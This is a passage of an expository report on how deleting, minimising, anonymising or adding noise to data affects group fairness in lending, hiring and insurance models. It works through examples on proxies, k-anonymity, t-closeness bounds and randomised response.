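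INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* reports that discrimination was nearly 2.8 times as high, and profit about 0.25% lower, without data on sex. The figure of 2.8 is based on positive predictive value, the share of approved applicants who repay, and doesn't directly measure selection rates. In the lending example, 78% of approved women and 80% of approved men repay when the model knows their sex. Without that information, the figures are 90% and 80%, which suggests that the lender is holding women to a higher standard.

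Omitted-variable bias explained the discrimination in the conventional statistical models. In the machine learning models, the discrimination came from the training procedure, which constructed and selected features differently when sex was removed from the data. These models were still less discriminatory, more accurate and more profitable than the conventional ones.

Kelley and colleagues also tried remedies that use sex only during training, such as counting women more heavily or leaving out some of the men. In the lending example, if every woman's record counts twice, 104 of the 160 records with short histories show repayment. That is exactly 65%, so the lender approves everyone.

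| How the lender uses sex | Women approved | Men approved | Ratio of lower to higher rate | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In each decision | 100% | 80% | 0.80 | €74,000 |
| Not at all | 40% | 80% | 0.50 | €68,000 |
| Only to rebalance the training data | 100% | 100% | 1 | €62,000 |

Rebalancing costs money here because the lender also approves 40 men, only half of whom repay. In the simulation with real data, rebalancing also reduced discrimination at some cost.

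A lender active in several countries can train a second model to predict applicants' sex where it may collect that information, then use the model where it may not. The predictions were up to 91% accurate, and using them reduced discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. But this defeats the purpose of the privacy rule, because the lender infers the information the law forbids it to ask for.

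Guesses about group membership are less useful for equalising the groups' predictions. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) find in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* that applying group-specific corrections to guessed groups generally fails to equalise the predictions. The best method depends on how likely each person is to belong to either group, so even a model that never receives the attribute ends up estimating it.

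These results may not hold for every lender, but a study of a Mexican lender is consistent with them. In *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024) found that using separate models for women and men made lending fairer, with no substantive effect on how well the models predicted repayment.

### Checking the data first

Amir Haeri and Zweig (2020), in *The Crucial Role of Sensitive Attributes in Fair Classification*, propose two checks that an organisation can use to judge in advance whether deletion will do harm. One compares the distribution of each feature between the groups, separately for people with good and bad outcomes. The other compares how hard it is to separate good outcomes from bad ones within each group. Large differences suggest that a single model may fit the majority and misjudge everyone else. For instance, the best female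 candidates for a job might stand out by their university grades and the best male candidates by their experience. A model trained mainly on men would then give more weight to experience, even when scoring women.

They tried this on three data sets, training one model without the attribute, one with it, and one with a separate model for each group:

| Data set | People | Attribute | Effect of using the attribute |
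|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending in Florida) | 6,172 | Race | Fairer on three of four measures |
| Adult (income) | 32,561 | Sex | Fairer on all four |
| Bank (telephone marketing in Portugal) | 4,521 | Age | Slightly less fair on all four |

The first check had found differences between the groups in most features of the COMPAS and Adult data but in fewer features of the Bank data, so it predicted the pattern correctly. But three data sets are not many, and the smaller age group in the Bank data had only 150 people, too few to detect moderate differences reliably or to train a good separate model.

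INSEAD Knowledge attributes much of the harm to women making up only about a fifth of past borrowers worldwide, so that a model's predictions for the average applicant are based mostly on how men behave. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, give reason to doubt that underrepresentation alone matters so much. They altered the training data of seven data sets, removing members of the disadvantaged group in some versions and changing some of its good outcomes to bad ones in others. They also made proxies stronger or weaker, then tested the models on unaltered data. Removing people did less harm than researchers commonly assume, while biased labels combined with proxies could do far more. This fits the hiring example, where neither the managers' prejudice nor the part-time column would have hurt women on its own once the employer had deleted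 sex.

### Finding proxies

Ceccon and colleagues measure proxies by how well all the features together predict the protected attribute. Sharma tests features one at a time and looks for their most revealing values, because an average can hide them. For example, a yes-or-no feature might be "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for a few of its members. A "yes" then identifies someone as a member with certainty, even though the feature's overall correlation with the group is weak.

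Sharma's test flags a feature if, within some range of its values, the group's share reaches the threshold

T = Bπ/(1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants. The organisation chooses B, which is how many times more common those values must be inside the group than outside it. With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the applicants and 37% for one that makes up 3%. If the threshold were 95% for both, counting a feature as a proxy would require evidence about 32 times as strong for the smaller group as for the larger one.

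Companies usually remove the features they identify as proxies, which makes their models less accurate. Sharma suggests adjusting those features instead. For example, the length of someone's credit history can reveal that they are old, so a lender could cap it. The capped feature would no longer identify older people but would still provide some information about how they handle credit.

A feature can cause disparate impact without being a strong proxy for the protected attribute. In the lending example, short work histories are only three times as common among women as among men. They would pass Sharma's test with B = 19, even though the lender refuses 60% of the women because of them.

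Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, asks whether a feature has predictive power beyond what it reveals about the protected attribute. A bank might find that a change of surname and the number of joint accounts predict default. If their predictive power vanishes once the bank adds marital status to the model, they were only proxies for divorce. Fagan would have companies remove proxies whenever this does not reduce accuracy, and would compare equally accurate models by their total reliance on proxies. Fagan suggests that lawmakers could also cap this reliance to address cases where removing a proxy slightly reduces accuracy.

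All these methods need the protected attribute, or at least an estimate of it. A company that has deleted the column can no longer check how well its other columns predict that attribute.

### Anonymous CVs and "ban the box"

In 2009 and 2010, the French public employment service also tested deletion in hiring, with about 1,000 firms that had agreed to take part. It gave a randomly chosen group of these firms CVs without names, addresses and other personal details. The economists Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon evaluated the results, defining minority candidates as people from immigrant families or deprived neighbourhoods.

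| CVs | Minority candidates interviewed | Other candidates interviewed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With names | 1 in 10 | 1 in 8 | 0.80 |
| Anonymous | 1 in 22 | 1 in 6 | 0.27 |

The researchers give two reasons. Firms that volunteered tended to be those that already treated minority candidates relatively well, so there was less prejudice for anonymity to prevent. Anonymity also stopped recruiters from making allowances. A recruiter who knows that a candidate grew up in a poor suburb may give less weight to a gap in the CV. A compulsory scheme would also reach firms that discriminate, and might help minority candidates there.

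"Ban the box" laws in the US stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. Among employers that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more after it. Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen estimated that the laws reduced employment among young Black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points.

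Neither of these cases involves a classifier. "Ban the box" removes the criminal record rather than a protected attribute, and employers apparently used race to guess who had one. A classifier that never receives race can't do this directly, but it can do something similar with names or postcodes if that improves its accuracy on the training data. The French result applies more easily to classifiers. A gap in a CV, like a short work history, can mean different things in different groups, and a model can't learn the difference without data on group membership. Even with that data, though, a model will make allowances only if the outcomes in its training data justify them, whereas a sympathetic recruiter may make them anyway.

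### Car insurance after *Test-Achats*

Insurance is closer to lending, because insurers set prices with statistical models. EU law used to let member states allow insurers to charge men and women different premiums if accurate statistics supported it. *Injustice by Generalization* recounts the challenge to this rule by Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, and two men who paid more for life insurance than women of the same age. In March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck the rule down, with effect from 21 December 2012.

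In Britain, the main worry was that young women, who are safer drivers than young men, would pay more for car insurance. The government had forecast that their premiums would rise by up to 25% and that men's would fall by 10%, according to HM Treasury's *The Use of Gender in Pricing Insurance Policies* (2019). Newcastle University (2016) reports that the comparison website GoCompare looked at 7 million quotes from the year around the change and found that premiums had fallen by £146 overall and risen only for women aged 17 to 20, by £9. Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance* reports increases for all women under 30, and attributes the general fall in premiums more to the market than to the ruling. The Treasury concluded that the data were too scarce to measure the effect, partly because insurers had meanwhile found new ways to assess risk, such as devices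 that record how people drive.

The German study by Aseervatham and colleagues avoids this problem by recalculating premiums using about 37,700 contracts from one insurer in 2011. Dropping sex from the pricing formula removed nearly all of its effect for most drivers, but not for young and old drivers. Proxies mattered most for young women, and engine power is a likely proxy. Among drivers aged 21 to 25, the men's cars averaged 78 kilowatts and the women's 59. A formula without sex can put more weight on engine power, so young women would keep part of their old discount.

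People disagree about whether features such as occupation are proxies for sex. A 2015 study by McDonald, which Andreeva and Matuszyk cite, found that such features kept British premiums for men and women different after the ruling. Actuarial Post denies that occupation is a proxy for sex. The law firm Pinsent Masons warned insurers that charging builders more could be indirect discrimination, because most builders are men, and that using a feature such as shoe size as a direct substitute for sex would be unlawful. If builders really have more accidents, the insurer could offer that as a justification, but it would have none for using shoe size.

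### The case for deletion

The most profitable model in the lending example treats a woman and a man with identical work histories differently because of their sex. In the EU this is direct discrimination, and *Test-Achats* shows that insurers can't justify it with accurate statistics. The model also refuses 40 men, 20 of whom would have repaid, and no change they could make to their applications would get them a loan.

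Many people share the objection. Aseervatham and colleagues cite a survey in five European countries in which respondents generally accepted that insurers charge people different premiums, but sex and age were among the reasons they accepted least. Deletion also has practical advantages. Deleted data can't be stolen, and when the labels reflect prejudice, as in the hiring example, a model given everyone's sex can reproduce that prejudice more exactly.

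These are good arguments against using the attribute in individual decisions. The lender might still be able to help the 60 women by finding out why they repay so reliably. Perhaps many of them worked steadily for ten years and then took a career break. Asking about earlier jobs would identify them without using their sex, and would also help men who had taken a break. The lender would have to collect more data, but about careers rather than a protected attribute.

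### Training, decisions and audits

The arguments against using the attribute are weaker when it is used only in training. With rebalanced data or Pope and Sydnor's method, the model doesn't need a new applicant's sex as an input, and two people with the same features get the same result. But the lender must still collect the attribute for its training data, and it considers how each group will fare when choosing the model, which may raise separate legal questions.

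Using the attribute only in audits is the easiest to defend, because it affects neither the training nor any individual decision. Kelley and colleagues want companies to be allowed at least this much, so that they can "check whether their models do any harm", as Smith School of Business' *AI Bias When Antidiscrimination Laws Turn Sour* quotes them, and they want companies to be accountable for how they use the data. (In the EU, permission to hold the attribute for this purpose depends partly on which attribute it is.)

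Keeping data on gender makes it easier for a company to audit its decisions for bias. When customers accused the Apple Card of discriminating against women in 2019, Goldman Sachs, the bank behind it, replied that it didn't know its customers' gender. This was a reasonable answer to a charge of direct discrimination, but a bank without that data can't compare its approval rates for women and men unless it first estimates each customer's gender. Amazon removed names and gender from the CVs it used to train a hiring model, but the model still disadvantaged women because it had learned from a mostly male workforce. Amazon had kept the data on gender, according to INSEAD Knowledge, so it discovered the problem before using the model on real applicants.

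## Minimising and anonymising data: effects on group outcomes

The GDPR limits a lender to the personal data its purpose requires, so even after deleting the column for sex, the lender must consider whether it needs each applicant's exact age, full postcode and complete bank statements. It may also have to anonymise its records if it wants to share them or keep them indefinitely. In practice, both tasks involve making some values less precise and deleting others, which can widen, narrow or hide the gap in outcomes between groups.

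### Turning minimisation into an algorithm

The GDPR doesn't explain how to find out which data a model needs. Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues (2020), in *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models*, proposed a method for models already in use. It leaves the training data alone and coarsens only what the organisation collects from new applicants, as far as it can without changing too many of the model's predictions:

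1. Run the model on a set of records and note its predictions.
2. Train a decision tree, which sorts records by a series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate those predictions.
3. Turn the tree's questions into ranges. If the tree asks only whether someone is over 25 and whether they are over 40, three age bands are enough. A feature that the tree never asks about isn't needed.
4. Apply the ranges to other records and count how many of the model's predictions stay the same. This share is the *relative accuracy*.
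5. If the relative accuracy is above the target, cut off the lowest level of the tree, which merges some ranges, and test again. If it is below the target, restore the exact values of one feature at a time until the model reaches it.

The researchers tried this on a neural network that predicts how happy people are in their marriages, using data from an American social survey. With a target of 98%, marital status was unnecessary, and race was reduced from three categories to two, white and everyone else. The test set of 2,446 people had 2,085 distinct records before coarsening and 222 afterwards, which made it much harder to single anyone out. With a target of 100%, there were still 2,054 distinct records, so nearly all the privacy came from letting 2% of the predictions change. Auditors, however, cannot use the coarsened records to compare Black people with members of other minorities.

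Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, apply minimisation to the training data and choose separately for each person which values to keep. They state it as an optimisation problem:

minimise the number of values kept, subject to L(kept values) − L(all values) ≤ α

L is the average error, measured on the full data, of a model trained on the values in brackets, and α is the largest increase that the organisation accepts. On records of bank customers, deleting more than 80% of the values reduced accuracy by 2%. But an attacker can often reconstruct deleted values from the ones that remain, because people's characteristics are correlated. The same correlations allow a model to infer a protected attribute from proxies, so a much smaller file may still reveal a good deal about group membership.

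These are two methods among many. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) distinguish between removing whole records and reducing what each record contains by dropping, coarsening or perturbing a feature. Other methods turn records into codes that people can't read. Researchers often judge these methods by how much accuracy the model loses on its task. The survey mentions disparate impact metrics as a way to measure fairness, but lists fairness among objectives "more loosely tied" to minimisation.

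### How a small group can absorb all the errors

An average accuracy target doesn't control how errors are divided between groups. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 950 from the majority and 50 from a minority, and approves 60% of each group. It then minimises its data with an accuracy target of 98%, which allows 20 decisions to change.

| Approvals that become refusals | Majority approved | Minority approved | Disparate impact ratio |
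|---|---|---|---|
| None | 570 of 950 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 1 |
| 19 majority, 1 minority | 551 of 950 (58%) | 29 of 50 (58%) | 1 |
| 20 minority | 570 of 950 (60%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 0.33 |

The last two rows have the same relative accuracy. In general, if a fraction α of all decisions may change and a group makes up a fraction p of the applicants, up to α/p of the group's decisions may change. Here that is 0.02/0.05, or 40%. If p is no larger than α, the model could change its decision on every member of the group and still meet the target.

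This could easily happen without any prejudice. Perhaps most of the minority are recent immigrants with no credit history in the country, and the model judges them by their repayment record abroad. That field is blank for nearly everyone else, so dropping it changes few decisions overall and looks like a cheap way to save data. Goldsteen's method has a similar tendency, because it cuts the tree from the bottom, where each question usually concerns only a few people. (The errors could also favour the minority. If the 20 changed decisions were all minority refusals, the lender would approve all 50.)

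One remedy is to apply the target to each group as well as to everyone together. The lender could then change no more than one decision about the minority. It would need to know the group of each person in the test data, but not of new applicants. The per-group target keeps the minimised model close to the original in every group, so if the original had a ratio of 0.60, the minimised version will probably have a similar one.

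### Neither principle comes first

Biega and Finck (2021) argue in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* that the duty to minimise data doesn't override fairness, because Article 5 of the GDPR doesn't rank its principles. On their reading, a lender couldn't dismiss effects on groups as a side effect of complying with that duty. They cite simulations of recommender systems in which using less data reduced average accuracy only slightly but affected some users and demographic groups more than others.

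Telling a company to respect both principles equally doesn't help much when they conflict, but Biega and Finck think the wording of the minimisation principle means the two can be reconciled. It requires data to be "adequate", so if a model performs badly for a group with few records in the training data, the company may have to collect more data about that group.

This argument is persuasive for ordinary data such as the foreign repayment records, but it depends largely on how the lender describes its purpose. The lender needs those records to predict defaults reliably for every group of applicants, but they add almost nothing if the purpose is to predict defaults accurately on average. The argument is harder to apply to data on ethnic origin or health, because Article 9 restricts such data separately.

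### Three standards for anonymised tables

According to a finding from 2000, postcode, gender and date of birth together uniquely identify 87% of Americans. Computer scientists responded with standards for how alike the records in a published table must be. The best known are k-anonymity, ℓ-diversity and t-closeness.

This invented table lists ten past borrowers. Age and postcode are the quasi-identifiers, and the lender wants to keep secret whether each borrower defaulted. The last two columns show what the lender publishes.

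| Row | Age | Postcode | Group | Defaulted | Published age | Published postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1012 | majority | yes | 20–29 | 101x |
| 2 | 26 | 1015 | majority | yes | 20–29 | 101x |
| 3 | 27 | 1013 | majority | yes | 20–29 | 101x |
| 4 | 29 | 1018 | majority | yes | 20–29 | 101x |
| 5 | 41 | 1024 | majority | yes | 40–49 | 102x |
| 6 | 43 | 1021 | majority | no | 40–49 | 102x |
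| 7 | 46 | 1027 | majority | no | 40–49 | 102x |
| 8 | 48 | 1022 | majority | no | 40–49 | 102x |
| 9 | 33 | 1093 | minority | no | row deleted | row deleted |
| 10 | 58 | 1095 | minority | no | row deleted | row deleted |

A table is *k-anonymous* if every combination of quasi-identifier values appears in at least k rows. Rows that share a combination form a *cell*. With ten-year age bands and shortened postcodes, rows 1 to 4 form one cell and rows 5 to 8 another, so both meet the standard for k = 4. Rows 9 and 10 are each alone in their cell. The lender could publish everyone as "20–59, 10xx", but the table would then have no useful information about age or postcode. Anonymisation software usually avoids this by deleting the few rows that don't fit, which is called *suppression*.

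Suppression removes only 20% of the rows here, but those rows include every member of the minority. The default rate rises from 50% to 62.5%, because both minority borrowers had repaid. A model trained on the published table has no data on minority borrowers or anyone from their district. Members of small groups often have unusual combinations of characteristics, so suppression tends to remove a larger share of their records.

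k-anonymity also has a weakness as a privacy standard. All four people in the first cell defaulted, so anyone who knows that a certain 24-year-old from district 101x is in the table learns that this person defaulted. *ℓ-diversity* requires each cell to contain at least ℓ different values of the secret column. For ℓ = 2, the first cell fails and the second passes.

*t-closeness* is usually stricter. It requires the secret column's distribution in each cell to be within a distance t of its distribution in the whole table. For a yes-or-no column, the distance is usually the difference between the two shares of "yes" values. The second cell has a default rate of 25%, compared with 62.5% in the published table, so the distance is 0.375 and the cell fails for t = 0.2. The lender can satisfy either standard by merging the two cells, but then all eight rows have the same age band and postcode, and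 a model can learn nothing from those features.

### What counts as anonymous in European law

None of these standards makes a table legally anonymous, because no value of k, ℓ or t guarantees that nobody can identify the people in it. The risk of identification depends partly on what other data someone can link to the table. In *Implications of Data Anonymization on the Statistical Evidence of Disparity*, Xu and Zhang (2022) write that technical research on deleting and coarsening data almost stopped in the late 2010s for this reason, although companies and government agencies still use these methods widely.

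The European Data Protection Board adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) on 7 July 2026 and invited comments until 30 October. Once final, the guidelines will replace an opinion from 2014. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), information can be anonymous either because it doesn't relate to a person or because nobody can identify the person it relates to. The same data set can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, because the draft follows the Court of Justice's decision in *EDPS v SRB*, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

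If the lender sends the eight published rows to a university and keeps the originals, it can probably still match the rows to its customers, so they remain personal data for the lender, though they may be anonymous for the university. If so, the university could train a credit model on them without complying with the fairness principle at that stage. But once the lender uses the model on a real applicant, it is processing that person's data, and both the fairness principle and the equality directives apply again. A lender therefore can't avoid responsibility for a gap by pointing out that the training data were anonymous.

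### An experiment with anonymised training data

The most thorough test of what anonymisation does to group outcomes is by Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*. They used three data sets:

| Data set | People | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | 45,849 | Income above the median |
| Compas (defendants in Florida) | 5,278 | A risk score above the median |
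| ACSIncome (US census survey) | about 160,000, a 10% sample | Income above the median |

The researchers applied k-anonymity with values of k up to 100, 2-diversity, and t-closeness with t between 0.45 and 0.55. They then trained models on 80% of each data set and tested them on the rest, coarsened in the same way. They repeated each experiment 40 times with new random splits and measured gaps by sex and race. Most of the experiments used XGBoost, an algorithm that combines many decision trees. They checked the results with random forests, a neural network and LightGBM, which is similar to XGBoost.

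The largest reported effects were on the Adult data, for men and women. Without anonymisation, the equal opportunity difference was about 0.2, which means that the model recognised men with high incomes about 20 percentage points more often than women with high incomes. At k = 100, the difference was nearly 0.8. The statistical parity difference, which is the gap between selection rates, rose from 0.38 to almost 0.68. Since the higher selection rate can't exceed 100%, the disparate impact ratio was at most 0.62 without anonymisation and at most about 0.32 at k = 100. The model would therefore have failed the four-fifths rule even without anonymisation.

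The paper's abstract gives the worsening as "up to four orders of magnitude", which would be a factor of 10,000. The rise from 0.2 to 0.8 is fourfold, and it is described that way in the body of the paper. An equal opportunity difference that starts at 0.2 can grow at most fivefold, because its maximum is 1.

The effect was weaker elsewhere. For race in the Adult data, the gaps grew only slightly and only for some values of k. On Compas and ACSIncome, at least two of the three group measures got worse. The amount of training data and the choice of algorithm made little difference.

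The setup was also deliberately harsh. Arcolezi and colleagues treated every column except the outcome as a quasi-identifier, including sex and race, and let the software delete up to 20% of the rows. With less deletion, the software couldn't reach the higher values of k. A lender that coarsens only age and postcode would lose much less information, so the fourfold rise is a poor guide to what would happen to its model.

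Deleting more rows had mixed effects. The researchers fixed k at 10 and let the software delete between 10% and 50% of the rows. In the Adult data, the gaps by race shrank slightly at moderate levels of deletion, perhaps because the deleted rows were outliers. In ACSIncome, they stayed the same or grew. Deletion can remove a whole minority, as in the ten-row table, but these results don't show that it widens gaps in general.

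Arcolezi and colleagues recommend moderate settings such as k = 10. They also advise against splitting incomes at the median, because gaps were largest there and smaller when the model predicted, for example, whether someone was in the top or bottom fifth. The second recommendation is weaker because a difference in percentage points has to be small when a model selects almost nobody or almost everybody. The ratio can still be very poor in those cases, as in the earlier bell-curve example.

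### Why coarsening can separate the groups

The paper attributes the wider gaps to distorted relationships between group, features and outcome. An example shows one way this could happen. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women have high incomes. A model with detailed records might identify all the high earners. It would then select 60% of the men and 40% of the women, a ratio of 0.67.

Now suppose anonymisation makes every feature except sex too coarse to be useful. Most men have high incomes and most women don't, so the model makes the fewest mistakes by selecting every man and no woman. The ratio falls to 0 and the equal opportunity difference rises from 0 to 1. If anonymisation also removes sex, the model has to treat all 200 people alike, which removes the gap but also makes the model useless.

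Sex is likely to lose less detail in coarsening than most features. It usually has only two values in such data, each shared by many people, whereas exact ages and job titles make records unique. A model trained on the coarsened table may therefore rely more heavily on sex.

The example also explains why scores for *individual fairness* improved in the experiment. These scores measure whether a model treats similar people similarly. One of them averages the differences between the predictions for each person and for that person's nearest neighbours in the data, and it fell almost to zero once k reached 10. But a model that selects all the men and none of the women also gets a perfect score if it compares women only with other women, since they all get the same prediction. Arcolezi and colleagues warn that the improvement comes mainly from making the inputs alike and may not mean that anyone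 receives fairer treatment. A company that advertised such a score could mislead people badly. (A third individual measure, which looks for the largest jump in predictions between similar people, gave mixed results.)

### When anonymisation limits disparate impact

Ruggieri (2014), in *Using t-closeness anonymity to control for non-discrimination*, proves that t-closeness puts a limit on discrimination, which seems to contradict the experiment. The limit depends on both t and the measure of discrimination.

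To derive the limit for the disparate impact ratio with two groups, let p₀ be the disadvantaged group's share of all applicants and p₁ the advantaged group's share. The table satisfies t-closeness for the *group* column, so in every cell each group's share is within t of its overall share. The lender sees only each applicant's cell and treats everyone in a cell alike.

For each cell, let n be its share of all applicants, s the share of its members whom the lender selects, and q the disadvantaged group's share of its members. The disadvantaged group's selection rate is the sum of n × s × q over all the cells, divided by p₀. Since q is never below p₀ − t, that rate is at least

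S × (p₀ − t)/p₀ = S × (1 − t/p₀)

where S is the overall selection rate. By the same reasoning, the advantaged group's selection rate is at most S × (1 + t/p₁). Dividing one by the other gives

DI ≥ (1 − t/p₀)/(1 + t/p₁)

If 40% of applicants are women, 60% are men and t is 0.05, the ratio is at least 0.875/1.083, or 0.81. This holds for any model the lender trains on the coarsened features, even one it designed to exclude women.

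A lender can come as close to discrimination as the bound allows. For example, if it has 400 female and 600 male applicants and selects only the 200 people in cells that are 35% female, it selects 70 women and 130 men. That is 17.5% of the women and 21.7% of the men, a ratio of 0.81.

The guarantee is much weaker for small groups:

| Disadvantaged group's share of applicants | Lowest possible ratio when t = 0.05 | Largest t that guarantees a ratio of 0.8 |
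|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.81 | 0.052 |
| 20% | 0.71 | 0.033 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.018 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.010 |

A cell that contains no members of a 5% minority is still within 0.05 of the overall share, so a lender could select only from such cells. To guarantee a ratio of 0.8 for this minority, t would have to be about 0.01, and cells would need to be large and mixed, which usually means coarser data and lower accuracy. The bound also doesn't cover people whose rows the software deleted, and it may fail if later applicants differ from those in the table.

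The experiment is compatible with the bound because the bound concerns t-closeness for the group column, while Arcolezi and colleagues applied t-closeness to the outcome, so that nobody could infer a person's income from the table. Sex was one of the quasi-identifiers, so a cell could contain only men or only women. In the example with 200 people, 60% of the cell of men and 40% of the cell of women are high earners, compared with 50% overall. The table therefore satisfies t-closeness for the outcome with t = 0.1, although a model trained on it selects every man and no woman. For the group column, the distance in each cell is 0.5, and the bound gives no guarantee.

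Their values of t were also very loose. They split incomes at the median, so about half the people in the Adult data had high incomes. Even a cell containing only high earners is about 0.5 away from the overall share, so a limit of 0.55 rules out nothing. A limit of 0.45 allows up to about 95% high earners in a cell. It isn't surprising, then, that t-closeness and plain k-anonymity gave such similar gaps at k = 100.

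A lender that wants both privacy and a limit on disparate impact should therefore treat ethnic origin or sex as the secret column when it forms the cells, and keep that column out of the model's inputs. Ruggieri adapts two existing anonymisation algorithms, Mondrian and Sabre, for this purpose. To make the groups hard to tell apart, the lender needs to know which group each person belongs to, as it does for Feldman's repair.

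The bound also does not show whether the lender selects the right people in each group. Creditworthy women may still lose loans because of defaults by the men in their cell, as they could when the lender deleted sex from the data.

### False gaps and hidden gaps

Even if nobody trains a model on a published table, anonymisation can also mislead an auditor who uses the table to look for discrimination. Xu and Zhang compare the gaps between groups in the original records with those in the anonymised version. Their results depend on whether the auditor uses a statistical significance test or a ratio.

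With a significance test, deleting data is more likely to create a false gap than to hide a real one. It tends to remove outliers, and with less variation within each group, the same difference between averages looks less like chance. Suppose that 200 women earn €30,000 on average and 200 men €31,400, with a standard deviation of €8,000 in each group. The z-score is 1.75, below the usual threshold of 1.96. If anonymisation deletes the 20 people with the most unusual pay from each group, the averages might stay the same while the standard deviation falls to €6,300. The z-score is then 2.1, and the auditor reports a significant gap. (Adding random noise usually has the opposite effect and hides real gaps from such a test.)

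With a ratio, the error can go either way, depending on whose rows disappear. In both of these invented cases, an employer has 200 majority applicants and selects half of them, and anonymisation deletes only minority applicants:

| Minority applicants selected, original records | Ratio | Rows deleted | Minority applicants selected, published table | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 1 | 6 who were selected | 4 of 14 | 0.57 |
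| 6 of 20 | 0.60 | 8 who were refused | 6 of 12 | 1 |

In the first case, an employer with equal selection rates appears to discriminate, while in the second, an employer with a large gap appears perfectly fair. The auditor can't detect either error from the published table.

Some official rules remove the group column where a group is small. Xu and Zhang reproduce the rules that Texas uses for its public data on hospital patients. If a hospital has fewer than ten patients of the same race, the state removes race and ethnicity from their records. A hospital that treated nine Black patients therefore has no patients identified as Black in the public data, and outsiders cannot check whether it treated them differently. Statewide figures for Black patients also leave out these patients, so they mainly describe hospitals that treat many Black patients. If the gap in treatment is wider at hospitals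 with few Black patients, those figures understate it.

An organisation can avoid much of this by calculating selection rates from the original records before it anonymises them, and publishing the rates with the table. It could also report how many rows each group lost. But even these figures could reveal something about individuals in groups as small as nine people, so the organisation may need several years of data before it can publish them safely.

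## Adding noise for privacy: effects on group outcomes

Coarsening makes the values in a table less precise and suppression removes some of them, but the values that remain are true. An organisation can also protect people by randomly making some values false. Nobody can then be sure about any one person, but over many people the errors follow a known pattern that an analyst can correct for.

### Differential privacy

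*Differential privacy* measures how much protection such noise gives. A procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets that differ in one person's record and for any possible result,

P(result | first data set) ≤ e^ε × P(result | second data set)

A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. The two probabilities differ by a factor of at most 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and almost 3,000 at ε = 8. *Automated discovery of trade-off between utility, privacy and fairness in machine learning* (Ficiu, Lawrence and Paleyes, 2023) points out that there is no agreed value of ε below which a procedure counts as private.

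In *central* differential privacy, an organisation holds the exact records and adds noise to what it computes from them, such as a published count or a trained model. In *local* differential privacy, noise is added to each person's record before the organisation collects it, so people don't have to trust the organisation with their exact data. Only local noise is a form of preprocessing, because it changes the data before training.

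### Randomised response

The simplest local method, *randomised response*, is older than the theory of differential privacy. Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) describes a version for gender. Each person secretly flips a coin and tells the truth if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer "female" for heads and "male" for tails. A woman then answers "female" with probability 0.75 and a man with probability 0.25. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

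For any ε, the usual version reports the true group with probability

p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1)

and the other group otherwise. Among all methods for a yes-or-no attribute with the same ε, this one allows the most precise estimates, according to *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026). At ε = 1, p is 0.73. Someone who thought an applicant equally likely to be a woman or a man would be only 73% sure after seeing the report.

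*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn uses the method when it checks its ranking systems for racial gaps. About 6% of its US members have volunteered their race. With six categories and ε = 4.5, the method leaves an answer unchanged with probability 0.947. This alone gives weak protection, and LinkedIn relies more on encryption and on deleting the data after each measurement. It decided against keeping a permanent table of noisy answers, partly because it didn't want to store deliberately false statements about members' race.

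### What the noise does to the ratio

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for a job, and the employer selects 300 of the women and 500 of the men, a disparate impact ratio of 0.60. An auditor knows who was selected but has only noisy reports of each person's sex. At ε = 1, about 731 women and 269 men appear in the records as women. The selection rate in this mixed group is

0.73 × 30% + 0.27 × 50% ≈ 35%

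The people recorded as men have a rate of about 45%, so the ratio appears to be 0.79. With slightly stronger privacy, the employer would pass the four-fifths rule.

| ε | Probability of a true report | Ratio in the noisy records | Applicants needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1 | 0.60 | 1 times as many |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 4.8 times |
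| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 17 times |

The auditor can recover the truth because the probability of a false report is public, as *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2022) notes. At ε = 1, about 354 of the 800 selected people appear as women. If all 800 had been men, about 215 would have appeared as women anyway (0.269 × 800), and each real woman adds 0.462 to that number on average, the difference between 0.731 and 0.269. The estimate is therefore

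women selected = (354 − 215)/0.462 ≈ 300

The same calculation for all 2,000 applicants gives 1,000 women, so their selection rate is 30%. Warner's estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, provided that people or their devices follow the procedure.

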